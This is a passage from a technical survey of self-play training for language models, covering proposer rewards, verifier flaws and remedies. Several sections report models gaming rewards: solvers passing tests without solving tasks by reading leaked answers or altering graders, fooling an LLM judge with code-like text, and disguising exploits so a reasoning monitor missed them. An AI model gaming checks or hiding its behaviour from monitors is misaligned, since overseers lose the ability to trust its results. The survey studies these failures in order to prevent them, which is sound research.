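Sundaram and colleagues used Claude 4.5 Sonnet to judge whether the self-generated questions were well-posed (complete and solvable) and whether their answers were correct. They also calculated a diversity score, an estimate of the number of distinct ideas in a sample of 128 questions.

| Source of questions | Well-posed (%) | Correct answer (%) | Diversity score |
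|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained proposer | 53.6 | 23.2 | 34.9 |
| Difficulty-trained proposer | 63.5 | 55.5 | 10.8 |
| SOAR proposer | 70.0 | 36.5 | 32.0–34.7 |
| Promotion questions | 64.6 | 32.8 | 28.3 |

Only a third of the promotion questions had correct answers, compared with more than half of the difficulty-trained proposer's questions, yet the promotion questions helped the solver more. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that clear, well-structured questions matter more than correct answers for a model that has stopped improving.

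The table supports the point about correct answers better than the point about clarity. The promotion questions and the difficulty-trained proposer's questions were about equally well-posed, so clarity can't explain why one group worked better. The two groups differed far more in diversity, and Sundaram and colleagues also think this probably explains the difficulty-trained proposer's weaker results. A direct test of whether correct answers matter would be to correct the answers to the promotion questions and train on them again.

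Wilson and colleagues found that unrelated errors in labels largely cancel, which may explain how so many wrong answers could do so little harm. The solver also earned a small reward for any answer in the required format, even a wrong one. But training on the target problems alone offered the same reward, so learning the format can't explain the difference between the two kinds of training.

### Writing lemmas for unsolved theorems: Self-Guided Self-Play

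SOAR's proposer has to find useful questions by trial and error because it never sees the targets. Self-Guided Self-Play, the method in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), shows the proposer each target and asks for a simpler theorem that would help prove the target. The method works in Lean 4, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, whose compiler checks every proof.

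The targets are 3,323 theorems, from school level to undergraduate level. In each round, the solver makes eight attempts at every target. For each target it has never solved, the proposer writes one related theorem, which the solver also attempts eight times. A third model, the Guide, scores how useful the new theorem looks. All three models start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B but have separate parameters, and the Guide's parameters stay fixed during self-play.

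The proposer's reward is the product of a difficulty score and the Guide's score. If s is the solver's pass rate on the new theorem, the difficulty score is

$$R_{\text{solve}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s \text{ is in the top 30\% of the batch} \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The Guide rates the theorem's relevance to the target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4. It also sets redundancy to 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and to 0 otherwise. Its score is

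$$R_{\text{guide}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if complexity} \ge 3 \\ \max(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a new theorem has relevance 4, complexity 1 and no unnecessary premises, and the solver proves it in two of eight attempts. The Guide's score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the difficulty score is 0.75, so the product is 4.5, before the system rescales the rewards in each batch to lie between 0 and 1. A theorem with relevance 5 but complexity 3 gets no reward, whatever its pass rate.

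This reward relies on the Guide's prediction that one theorem will help with another, rather than on measured progress on the target. The prediction takes much less compute than 16 training runs but may be wrong. Among the last 300 targets to be solved, the solver trained on the related theorems more often as it approached a proof of the target. This is consistent with the related theorems helping, but a solver that was improving for other reasons would also find both the related theorems and the target easier.

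### How the proposer's theorems became needlessly complex

Bailey and colleagues removed the safeguards by taking the targets out of the proposer's prompt and dropping the Guide's score. The proposer then wrote many theorems that were difficult but provable. These theorems did not help with the targets, and the system did no better than reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

The system did better than reinforcement learning alone when the proposer still saw the targets but the Guide's score was removed. After about 4 million attempts, however, the proposer began to write long conclusions that joined several claims with "or". More than 80% of its theorems came to have such conclusions, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and its average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. A proof of "A or B or C" has to establish only one of the three claims, so the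 proposer can make an easy claim harder to find by surrounding it with false ones, without adding any useful mathematics.

Without the Guide, the method supplied more provable theorems for training, but the solver proved fewer targets. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the results and estimated that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it. This 1.6-point difference is only slightly larger than the fit's standard deviation of 1.1 points, but the version with the Guide was also ahead throughout training.

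The Guide's success at keeping theorems simple is weak evidence that it can recognize useful ones. Bailey and colleagues read the theorems from a long test run and instructed the Guide to mark down the flaws they found, including complicated "or" statements. Each new subject may need a similar inspection.

Leaving the proposer untrained also prevents this collapse. That version beat reinforcement learning alone but did worse than the version without the Guide, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the fixed proposer wrote. This result suggests that stopping the proposer's training early, as Wei and colleagues recommend, limits the solver's progress in longer runs.

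### Why the solver's attempts must keep varying

A difficulty reward also depends on variation among the solver's attempts. When the solver's entropy is very low, meaning it concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens, it writes nearly the same proof every time. It therefore proves a theorem in all eight attempts or in none. The difficulty score is zero in both cases, so the proposer can't learn which theorems are better.

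This happened when Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares attempts within a group. Entropy fell quickly, pass rates clustered at 0 and 1, and the proposer stopped improving. The estimated limit on solved targets was almost the same as for CISPO without self-play.

The main experiments therefore use a simpler algorithm, which makes correct proofs more probable only for theorems with a pass rate of 50% or less. This avoids further training on proofs the solver already finds easily. Entropy stayed stable during self-play, and the proposer kept finding theorems with intermediate pass rates. Bailey and colleagues suggest that CISPO might also work with an entropy bonus or a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

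### Results of the long Lean run

The main run produced over 6 billion tokens and went through the targets more than 230 times. The estimated limit on how many targets it could solve was 7% higher than the best reinforcement learning baseline's. After 6.3 million attempts, the 7B solver had proved more of the targets than a 671B version of the same model did with four attempts per target.

The result shows that a small model can overtake a much larger one with enough training and search, but it doesn't show that the small model is the better prover when both get the same number of attempts. The 6.3 million attempts amount to about 1,900 per target, including attempts at the related theorems, and a target counts as solved after a single success.

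After 8 million attempts, self-play had solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that the baseline never solved in 4 million. Some of that difference probably comes from the extra attempts, and some from chance, since these targets were chosen because the baseline failed on them. But the solver's chance of proving a target within eight attempts also rose steadily, so luck doesn't explain all of its progress.

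All these scores come from theorems the solver trained on. They are a fair measure if the goal is to solve a fixed list of problems, but they don't show how well the solver would do on other theorems.

### Estimating progress from gradients: CompassPlay

*CompassPlay* uses gradients to estimate a task's effect on the solver without a separate training run or a judge. The gradients show how a small change in each parameter would affect a loss, which is lower when the solver assigns a higher probability to a known correct solution.

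Let g be the gradient of the loss on a proposed task and g_ref the gradient of the average loss on a set of reference problems, L_ref. Training on the task moves the parameters θ a small distance η in the direction −g, which changes the reference loss to approximately

$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - \eta\,(g \cdot g_{\text{ref}})$$

The task therefore helps if the two gradients point in similar directions. The product g · g_ref also grows with the length of g, so a proposer could raise it by writing tasks with large gradients. The reward is instead the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

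$$r = \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\|g\|\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

If the reference gradient is (1, 0), its dot product is 6 with a task gradient of (6, 8) and 0.6 with a task gradient of (0.6, 0.8), but the cosine is 0.6 for both tasks. In a comparison of single runs, average accuracy late in training was 2.3 percentage points higher on coding and 3.0 higher on mathematics with the cosine than with the dot product. A task can earn the reward only if the solver passes it in some but not all attempts.

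The coding experiments use Absolute Zero's tasks with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The reference set is 32 problems from the MATH dataset with worked solutions, which are never shown to the proposer. Over three runs of 200 steps, average accuracy was 58.4 ± 0.2% on coding and 50.4 ± 2.9% on mathematics, 1.5 and 2.7 points higher than with the difficulty reward.

The gain in coding is about 3.5 times its standard error, while the larger gain in mathematics is only 1.5 times its standard error. The stronger evidence for a gain in coding is surprising because the reference set contained only mathematics. On MATH500, the benchmark most like the reference problems, training with the new reward gave 63.3%, below the 66.1% from a single run that trained only the solver. The reward seems to have helped, but little evidence suggests that it directed the solver toward the skills in the reference set.

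Computing the gradients also takes time. Runs with the gradient-based reward used 95 GPU-hours on average (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. When each was limited to 69 GPU-hours, the gradient-based reward led by 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. At 40 GPU-hours, the difficulty reward was ahead on both.

### What happens when the proposer sees the reference

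In *CompassPlay*'s Lean experiments, the proposer sees a target theorem that the solver has already proved and writes a related one. There is no outside set of solutions, so the gradient on the solver's own proof of the target serves as the reference.

The proposer soon learned to copy. By round 75, 96% of its eligible theorems were near-copies of theorems in its prompts. With a difficulty reward, the share had fallen below 1% by round 40. In a separate check, 77.5% of the theorems were the originals with the names changed. A copy has almost the same proof as the original and therefore almost the same gradient, so it earns a high reward without giving the solver anything new.

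To discourage copying, the experimenters multiplied the cosine by 1 − J, where J is the share of distinct tokens that the two theorems have in common, so an exact copy earns zero. The share of near-copies stayed below 0.5% from round 60 to round 150.

With this change, the system solved 2,031 of the 3,323 targets in 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 with the difficulty reward. It reached 2,010 after 93 rounds and 2,787 GPU-hours, 40% fewer GPU-hours than the 4,652 needed with the difficulty reward. The size of this saving is uncertain because each method was run only once, and because the system solves new targets slowly late in training, so a lead of a few targets can correspond to many rounds. Averaged over rounds 15 to 115, the system solved 13.6 more targets with the full reward than with the difficulty reward, 3.1 more with the cosine alone, and 7.9 fewer with novelty alone.

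Self-Guided Self-Play also shows targets to its proposer, but only those the solver has never proved. If the proposer copies one, the solver will almost always fail and the proposer will get no reward. The Guide is also instructed to give identical theorems the lowest relevance score. Sundaram and colleagues prevented copying by leaving example questions out of the proposer's prompt, after finding in early experiments that it often copied them. Showing the proposer the targets is therefore safe only if it gets no reward for copying them.

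### Learning to predict before seeing real data

A progress reward can also work without target problems. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, a 2026 preprint by Aditya Cowsik and colleagues, starts with two small untrained models, according to Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it*. The proposer writes short programs that produce sequences of symbols, and the solver learns to predict the next symbol. The proposer's reward depends on how much its sequences help the solver learn, so purely random sequences should earn little. With more computing power, the solver became better at predicting text, images, sounds, music, computer code and DNA, none of which it had trained on. The training also helped it learn faster from real data afterward, and the proposer's sequences came to include familiar patterns such as the Fibonacci sequence. However, the method can't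 teach facts about the world, and the researchers call it a proof of concept. It also tests prediction rather than the reasoning tasks that SOAR and CompassPlay address.

### The price of an outside target

Measuring progress by training takes a lot of compute. Over 200 steps, SOAR performs 3,200 short training runs, and Sundaram and colleagues used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours. *CompassPlay* includes a reimplementation of SOAR that used 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps. The trained model ended at 42.2% on coding and 33.2% on mathematics, below the untrained model's 46.6% and 40.5%. But this was one short run with several changes to the original method, so it is better evidence of how much compute SOAR needs than of how well it works.

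The measurements are also noisy, particularly when the targets are hard. With 64 targets, one more correct answer raises accuracy by 1.6 points. Suppose a copy of the solver trained on a given set gets one target right on average, with the number varying by chance. The average over four copies has a standard error of about half an answer, or 0.8 points. A promotion requires an average gain of only 1 point, so differences between the four sets in one step may be mostly noise. Easier targets would give steadier measurements, but the solver could then learn from them directly.

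A proposer can also overfit the targets by writing tasks that improve the solver's results only on those problems. SOAR's proposer has little opportunity to do this because it receives only four numbers per step, or 800 in a run of 200 steps. Some risk remains, since each MATH target comes up about 36 times in such a run and choosing the best of four sets favors sets that scored well by chance. But the gains on the test problems and on OlympiadBench show that the questions taught skills that carried over to other problems. CompassPlay uses the same 32 reference problems throughout its coding runs, and the improvement on coding benchmarks suggests that its tasks helped with other problems too.

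A progress reward also depends on how the system scores the targets. If a lenient judge accepts convincing mistakes, a task that teaches the solver to make them will raise the solver's score and earn the proposer a reward. SOAR compares the solver's answers with known ones and Self-Guided Self-Play checks them with the Lean compiler, so neither tests this risk. The risk would matter more for tasks such as writing or research, where reliable answers are hardest to obtain.

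## How a solver can earn reward without doing the task

A solver can game a verifier even when the verifier is frozen code, as in EvoEnv. Freezing the code preserves any errors in it, so a verifier that accepts certain wrong answers will keep accepting them.

Let V(y) be 1 if the verifier accepts an answer y and 0 if it doesn't, and let C(y) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training raises the probability of acceptance, which has two parts:

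$$P(V=1) = P(V=1,\, C=1) + P(V=1,\, C=0)$$

The function V stays fixed, but the solver's answers change with every update, and either the correct answers or the ones that exploit a flaw can become more common among those V accepts. Suppose one of eight attempts is correct, two exploit a flaw and five fail. GRPO gives each of the three accepted attempts an advantage of +1.29 and each failure −0.77. The two exploits together therefore get twice as much weight as the correct solution.

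Verifiers go wrong in several general ways, and freezing the code helps with only one of them.

| Flaw | What the verifier accepts | Does freezing help? |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete tests | Answers that are wrong only in untested cases | No |
| Loose parsing or tolerances | Wrong answers that resemble the right one | No |
| Leaked answers | Answers the solver copied instead of working out | No |
| Unprotected grader | Any answer, once the solver has altered the grading | Yes, if it covers every file the grading uses |

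Such flaws also occur in carefully built tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, corrupted the reference outputs of 40 scientific tasks in known ways and ran them through the tasks' own graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value of each table.

### A flaw that looks like a good task

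Self-written environments have a further problem, because the admission filter can favor certain flaws. EvoEnv admits an environment only if the solver passes some of eight instances and fails others. A scorer that accepts everything gives a pass rate of 1, so the filter rejects it. But suppose the solver can't do the task at all, and 30% of its attempts happen to trigger a flaw in the scorer. The environment then meets the difficulty condition with probability

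$$1 - 0.7^8 - 0.3^8 \approx 94\%$$

The pass rate is also exactly EvoEnv's target and close to the one that Absolute Zero's rule rewards most.

The training record would also look healthy. Every accepted attempt exploits the flaw, so GRPO makes exploitation more common. Unlike on hash questions, the pass rate would rise with practice, perhaps from 30% to 90%, as if the solver had mastered the task. EvoEnv may later show the retired environment to the proposer as an example, which could spread the flaw to new environments.

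More often, real successes and false passes will occur together. If the solver's true success rate is p and the verifier accepts a share f of its wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{p + f(1-p)}$$

With f = 0.05, this share is 5% when the solver's success rate on a task is 0.5, 31% when it is 0.1 and 71% when it is 0.02. The risk is greatest on hard tasks, as it is with lenient judges.

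The solver will try far more answers than EvoEnv's scorer tests do, and these attempts allow one more check with little extra work. If a question has only one correct answer, such as how many subsets add up to a target, and the scorer accepts two different answers, at least one is a false pass. The check can't help when a question has many correct answers or when the reference answer is wrong.

### Wrong repairs that passed their tests

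Rajan's audit gives some idea of how common false passes are. Its largest check covered SWE-smith, a set of tasks with bugs injected into real software projects. SWE-smith's developers released 5,016 records of an agent repairing these bugs, after using them to fine-tune an open model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. They had kept a record only if the repair passed the task's tests. The tests therefore acted as a reward, although the developers were selecting training data from a fixed set of tasks rather than running reinforcement learning.

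For each task in 12 projects, Rajan examined one extracted repair that did not match the reference fix. (7% of extracted repairs did match.) A language model wrote a script for each repair that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Of 873 repairs with a clear result, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input, and 169 (19.4%) behaved differently on inputs mentioned in the bug description.

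The 19.4% overstates the problem because many of these differences are harmless, such as a different order of output. A reviewing model judged 60 of the 169 repairs to be wrong, which is 6.9% of the 873. A second model agreed on 56 of them and judged 32 more to be wrong, so the estimate ranges from 6.4% (both models) to 10.5% (either model). No person labeled the cases. The same kind of review found 5.4% wrong repairs in a second training set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% in a third, Open-SWE-Traces.

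Some of the wrong repairs recognized the tests' inputs and handled them as special cases, but others were just incomplete. One of these loaded 400 components instead of 589. In Open-SWE-Traces, seven of the nine wrong repairs were incomplete or broke something else. In the other two tasks, the tests checked only unrelated changes, so a repair that ignored the bug still passed.

Rajan also measured how often a model that deliberately looks for flaws finds a passing patch that behaves differently from the reference fix. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found one in 22.4% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one in 57.8%, averaged over three runs. The tests were identical, so a verifier's error rate depends on the solver as well as on the code. A verifier that looks sound at the start of training may not remain sound as the solver improves.

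Both attackers saw an excerpt of the reference fix, which a solver in training would not see. Without the excerpt, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. Some of the differing patches may be valid alternatives. If only inputs from the bug description count, the rates for the two models with the excerpt are 8.2% and 21.8%. Models that are just trying to solve tasks produce far fewer false passes. Among 1,344 passing patches from a public leaderboard for another benchmark, DeepSWE, the review confirmed 12 as wrong (0.9%).

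### What false passes do to a small model

A false pass in the training data need not make the model worse. Zhang (2026) tested this directly in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, with the main analyses registered in advance. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 human-written Python problems from MBPP, for 400 steps and with five random seeds. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and MBPP+, which extends it, adds about 105 more. One group of runs used the original tests as the reward, and the other used the extra tests.

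About 15% of the attempts rewarded by the original tests failed the extra tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these attempts and found that 47.6% contained wrong programs. The rest failed for other reasons, such as extra tests that rejected correct code, invalid inputs or time limits. Training reward was 8.4 points higher with the original tests. But on 292 problems outside the training set, the models trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained on the original tests, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

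The upper limit is well below the registered margin for a harmful difference, which was 1.5 points. But that margin is wide, since 400 steps of training improved the models by only about two points. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain.

The false passes didn't become more common during training. Zhang sampled the untrained models on 11 groups of recurring errors and found that in nine groups, the untrained models' false passes contained the same wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. The tests seem to have rewarded mistakes the model was already making rather than taught it to look for flaws. Two other models with 1 to 1.3 billion parameters gave similar results, and false passes didn't increase in runs of 800 steps either, although the evidence for one of these models was too weak to rule out an increase.

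Because the errors existed before training, a check that takes little compute could predict where they would occur. Zhang drew 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and measured how many of the solutions that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This measure had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of false passes during training. A system that writes its own tasks could run the same check before admitting a task, but only if it had a stronger set of tests to compare with.

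### When one trick works on many tasks

Gaming grew much faster in an experiment by Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), reported in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*. They took 256 software tasks from an existing collection, divided them into eight families with different weaknesses, and trained Qwen3-4B on them with GRPO for 160 steps. Some families left expected answers where the solver could read them, and others let it change part of the grading. Gaming was rare for the first 50 steps, but in the last ten, 66% of attempts passed the tests without solving the task. On 120 new tasks with unrepaired verifiers, 83% of attempts passed this way.

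Part of the cause was the starting model, which the experimenters had first fine-tuned on 3,000 examples of gaming and 8,000 honest ones. The kind of flaw probably mattered too. A gap in the tests for one MBPP problem is of little use on the next, but a leaked answer file in one of Lu and colleagues' tasks resembles those in 31 others, so the solver can learn one trick and earn reward with it repeatedly.

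In self-written environments, an unusual mistake in one oracle affects only that environment. But a proposer that copies its answer-reading code from earlier examples could put the same weakness into hundreds of environments.

Language models used as judges can have such a general weakness. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of human-written tasks in a simulated smartphone. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with the expected ones, using exact checks for items such as identifiers and a language model for free text. When the researchers used the first version of this verifier as a reward for reinforcement learning, the agent learned to insert text resembling increasingly complex code into its actions, which led the judge to accept wrong answers. This happened on search tasks, where a successful agent takes only one action that the verifier checks.

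Adding a check on the style of the text stopped the exploit, but Froger and colleagues don't report how often the exploit occurred. They report that in a sample of 450 hand-labeled runs, 99% of those the verifier accepted were correct. A test like this measures the verifier's accuracy only on the behavior in the sample, and training can move the agent to behavior outside it.

### When one model writes both the tests and the answers

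If the proposer and solver share weights, they may overlook the same things, which lets wrong solutions pass the proposer's tests. Suppose each task of a certain kind has one special case, and the model overlooks it in 40% of its tests and 40% of its solutions. If the two mistakes are independent, 16% of solutions are wrong but pass. That share rises to 40% if the model always makes both mistakes on the same tasks.

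The rewards could strengthen this overlap, even without any intention to cheat. A flaw that the solver finds 30% of the time earns reward for both roles, and both updates change the same parameters. Whatever makes the model likely to write a particular flaw may also make it likely to give answers that trigger it.

Using a different model as the proposer may help less than expected. The three models in Zhang's experiment came from different developers, but their wrong programs tended to be accepted on the same problems, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.75.

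In a separate exploratory study, Zhang tested whether models can recognize their own false passes by reading the code. Each judge's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen false pass, so guessing would score 0.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 on its own programs and MiMo-v2.5-Pro scored 0.64 on its own. On programs by the 1.5B model, they scored 0.89 and 0.79. When they judged each other's programs, their scores were still between 0.59 and 0.64. Both judges had difficulty spotting the stronger models' mistakes, and Zhang could not establish whether judging their own code made any difference. A system in which the model reviews its own environments, as in EvoEnv, may therefore gain little from switching to another reviewer of similar ability.

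*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CURE, a method that trains one model to write both programs and tests. The coding problems come from an existing set of 4,500 and have trusted tests, which determine whether the model's programs are correct. The solver's reward depends only on these trusted tests, so the model can't raise it by writing lenient tests of its own.

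A self-written test earns reward for separating the right programs from the wrong ones. If W of the sampled programs are wrong and the test accepts a of those, its reward is

$$R_{\text{test}} = \begin{cases} W - a & \text{if the test accepts every correct program} \\ -a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose 6 of 16 programs are correct and 10 are wrong. A test that accepts all the correct programs and rejects 7 of the wrong ones earns 7. A test that accepts everything earns 10 − 10 = 0, and a test that rejects everything also earns 0. A test that rejects a correct program and accepts 2 wrong ones earns −2.

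On average over five benchmarks, training raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's tests that were correct from 27% to 60%. For the 14B model, the share rose from 40% to 83%. The accuracy of the models' programs rose by 5.3 points on average. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the 14B model's tests only for accepting every correct program, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests. The full reward made the tests more discriminating, but wrong programs still passed 36.5% of the correct ones.

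Using many tests can compensate for this, within limits. Let p_u be the probability that a self-written test is correct, p₀₁ the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and p₀₀ the probability that it passes an incorrect one. Wang and colleagues prove that as the number of independent tests grows, a correct program becomes almost certain to pass more of them than a wrong one if and only if

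$$\mu = p_u(1 - p_{01}) - (1 - p_u)\,p_{00} > 0$$

With the average rates from the 14B comparison (36.5% for p₀₁ and 9.1% for p₀₀), μ is positive as long as more than about 13% of the tests are correct. But these averages cover many wrong programs, and individual programs can differ. If a program has a bug that the model's tests never check for, it passes every correct test. Then p₀₁ = 1 and μ = −(1 − p_u)p₀₀, which cannot be positive, so no number of tests from that model will reliably rank the correct program higher. If the model writing the tests has the same blind spot as the solver, its tests would miss exactly these bugs.

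Wang and colleagues also used tests written by a trained 4B model as the only reward for a 14B model. After 150 steps, the 14B model had improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. This is encouraging evidence for model-written tests, but a different model from the solver wrote them, and that model had learned from trusted tests.

### Fixing the tests before training

The simplest remedy is to harden the verifier before training starts, for example by adding tests that block known exploits. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests for tasks from SWE-bench Verified and ran each test on its task's reference fix. Of the 105 tests that clearly passed or failed, 65 (61.9%) failed, so they would have rejected a correct solution. The errors included wrong import paths and assertions that reversed a function's documented behavior.

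A judging model did not reliably detect these errors. In a run without the check on the reference fix, the judge reported that seven of eight flawed tasks were repaired, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one was. A later version of the process, which decided every case by execution, produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong repairs in SWE-smith. Models can therefore write useful tests if the bad ones are screened out. These experiments used the reference fix for this screening, but a self-written task has only the reference that the proposer supplies.

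Hardening can also miss flaws. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing tasks for the SWE-bench Pro V2 benchmark. Rajan then attacked 100 of the remaining tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found false passes on 23. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, a repair model that examined the tasks before training fixed only 9 of 256, because the starting model rarely exploited the others.

### Penalties, filtering and repair during training

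Lu and colleagues compared several ways of responding to gaming during training. A system can penalize suspicious attempts, leave them or their tasks out of training, or repair the verifier. The last option is their own method, online environment repair, which works as follows:

1. The current verifier scores all attempts, and suspicious ones keep their reward.
2. A detector looks for signs of gaming in what the code does, such as changes to protected files or a different result in a clean copy of the environment.
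3. Qwen3-32B proposes a change to the environment. The system accepts it only if the task description and existing tests remain intact, the exploit now fails, and the reference solution and earlier honest attempts still pass.
4. The repaired environment replaces the old one in later steps, and the system tries the same repair on similar tasks.

The table gives the average share of attempts that gamed the tests during training, the same share on the 120 new tasks, and the percentage of new tasks that the model truly solved at least once in eight attempts. The starting model solved 24.2% of the new tasks.

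| Response to gaming | Gaming in training (%) | Gaming on new tasks (%) | New tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 83.0 | 21.7 |
| Penalty, monitor reads reasoning and code | 39.6 | 86.9 | 24.2 |
| Penalty, monitor reads only code | 0.25 | 0.0 | 39.2 |
| Penalty, detector runs the code | 0.14 | 0.0 | 38.3 |
| Remove flagged tasks | 44.6 | 89.4 | 21.7 |
| Ignore flagged attempts | 0.23 | 0.1 | 40.0 |
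| Repair before training, task by task | 37.2 | 84.7 | 20.8 |
| Repair before training, copied to similar tasks | 0.05 | 0.3 | 41.7 |
| Online repair, copied to similar tasks | 0.06 | 0.0 | 46.7 |

The penalty based on the model's reasoning failed because the solver learned to disguise its exploits. For example, it described reading leaked answers as routine preparation. After step 67, the monitor caught less than 1% of the gaming. The two other penalties prevented gaming but also punished correct solutions. The monitor that read only code wrongly flagged 5.6% of them, and the detector that ran the code penalized some for being slow.

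Removing flagged tasks made matters worse. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of correct attempts, a task with 16 correct attempts has a 56% chance of being removed each time it comes up. By step 55, only 5 of the 256 tasks remained. Ignoring only the flagged attempts worked much better, but on hard tasks it sometimes left no successful attempt to learn from. Without countermeasures, gaming appeared 2.4 times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, as one would expect if false passes make up more of the reward on hard tasks.

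Online repair cut gaming from 36.9% to 0.06%, but several remedies that use fewer resources also kept it below 0.3%. The main advantage of online repair is that the model solved a larger share of new tasks. The evidence for this is weaker, because each of the paper's 20 runs tests a different condition with one random seed, and the lead over ignoring flagged attempts is 8 of 120 tasks. Still, five versions of online repair scored between 44.2% and 46.7%, above every other remedy. A sixth, which put repairs into effect only after 50 steps, scored 39.2% even though gaming stayed rare.

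### What repair leaves unsolved

In another test, Lu and colleagues used 32 tasks with protected graders and no leaked answers, but only two or three test cases each. The solver gamed these tasks with programs that passed the tests but were wrong on other inputs. The detector for forbidden behavior was of little use because these programs did nothing forbidden. The researchers then generated new inputs and looked for ones on which passing programs disagreed. Adding tests for those inputs cut gaming from 22.3% to 2.1% over 60 steps.

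The repairs hardly improved the solver. It solved 35.0% of new tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 31.7% for a run without repairs and 35.0% for a run in which gaming remained at 22% despite repairs. Zhang's experiment also produced far fewer false passes but almost no gain in ability. So far, the clearest benefit of repairing incomplete tests is that the reward measures the solver's progress more accurately.

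Repairing the environment doesn't stop a solver that has already learned to game tasks from gaming unrepaired ones. Lu and colleagues began repairs partway through training, with a model that gamed 88.3% of its training attempts. Gaming on the repaired tasks fell to zero within two steps, but after 80 steps the model still gamed new tasks with unrepaired verifiers 85.7% of the time.

All of these repairs were made to existing tasks. A version of the method without reference solutions did about as well, but it relied on earlier attempts that had passed the tests and that the detector had classified as honest. In an environment the model writes itself, both the reference answer and the set of attempts that pass depend on the proposer's oracle. If that oracle is the faulty counting program, which returns 7 instead of 2, the scorer could still reward only the wrong answer after a repair had closed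 every loophole in it.

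## Repetition, blind spots and plateaus in long runs

A self-play loop can stop improving even if every reference answer is correct and the solver never games the verifier. The proposer may keep writing variations on a few kinds of task, or never write tasks that require what the model doesn't know. The solver may also keep improving on the proposer's tasks but on nothing else.

Reinforcement learning encourages repetition. When one kind of task earns the proposer a high reward, the update makes that kind more probable, so it takes up more of the next batch. A kind of task that the proposer never writes earns nothing, so the reward can't make it more common.

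### When the supply of new tasks runs out

Pu and colleagues found that the runs their strict filter had kept from collapsing still plateaued. For about the first 160 steps of the Python run with grounded rewards for both roles, the proposer supplied new problems and the solver learned quickly. The solver then improved more slowly until about step 440, mostly by replaying stored problems, and after that it stopped improving.

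Late in the filtered run without grounded rewards, about 0.7% of proposals entered the training pool. The proposer generated 128 candidates per step, so the pool gained about one new task per step, while the solver trained on eight tasks per step.

Loosening the filter didn't help. The share of proposals entering the pool stayed flat at leak rates of up to 20% and rose only where training had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that the main limit was too few proposals of suitable difficulty for the solver, but they also attribute the ceiling to the proposer's limited capacity to invent new problems. Better control of difficulty would address the first problem and new material the second, but the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations. The proposer's reward, which is highest for tasks the solver fails on every attempt, may have worsened the shortage of suitable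 proposals. Pu and colleagues suggest a better curriculum or a regular supply of outside tasks, but tested neither.

### Small models level off first: Tool-R0

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used self-play to train models to call software tools, such as a flight search. The proposer and solver start as separate copies of one model. The proposer writes a user's request, a list of tools and the correct call. In each round, the system trains the proposer, freezes it, has it write 10,000 candidate tasks and trains the solver on 2,000 of them.

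After three rounds, the average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on five benchmarks had risen from 24.9% to 47.8%, and that of the 3B version from 44.0% to 48.5%. (The individual benchmark scores give averages that differ from these by up to 0.6 points.)

Acikgoz and colleagues then extended training to five rounds. The smaller models usually peaked around the third round and then leveled off or got slightly worse, while the 3B model kept improving. The researchers suggest that a small model reaches the limit of its knowledge sooner, after which the proposer and solver no longer push each other to improve. The 3B result fits this explanation, but five rounds of 50 steps are too few to show that a larger model would avoid a plateau.

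### Harder questions, but not more solvable problems

The proposer can keep making problems harder without widening the range of problems the solver can solve. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* examined Absolute Zero's training with 3B and 7B coder models. It took 800 deduction questions from different stages of the 7B run and had the trained and untrained models each answer every question eight times. Later questions were harder and led to longer answers, particularly from the trained model.

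Entropy fell during training at both sizes, so the models were concentrating on fewer answers. It fell less in a 3B run that left the proposer untrained. The paper suggests that updating both roles puts twice the pressure on the shared parameters. In the ordinary runs, entropy stayed higher in the proposer role than in the solver role.

To see whether training had made new problems solvable, the paper compared the models when each had many attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

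$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

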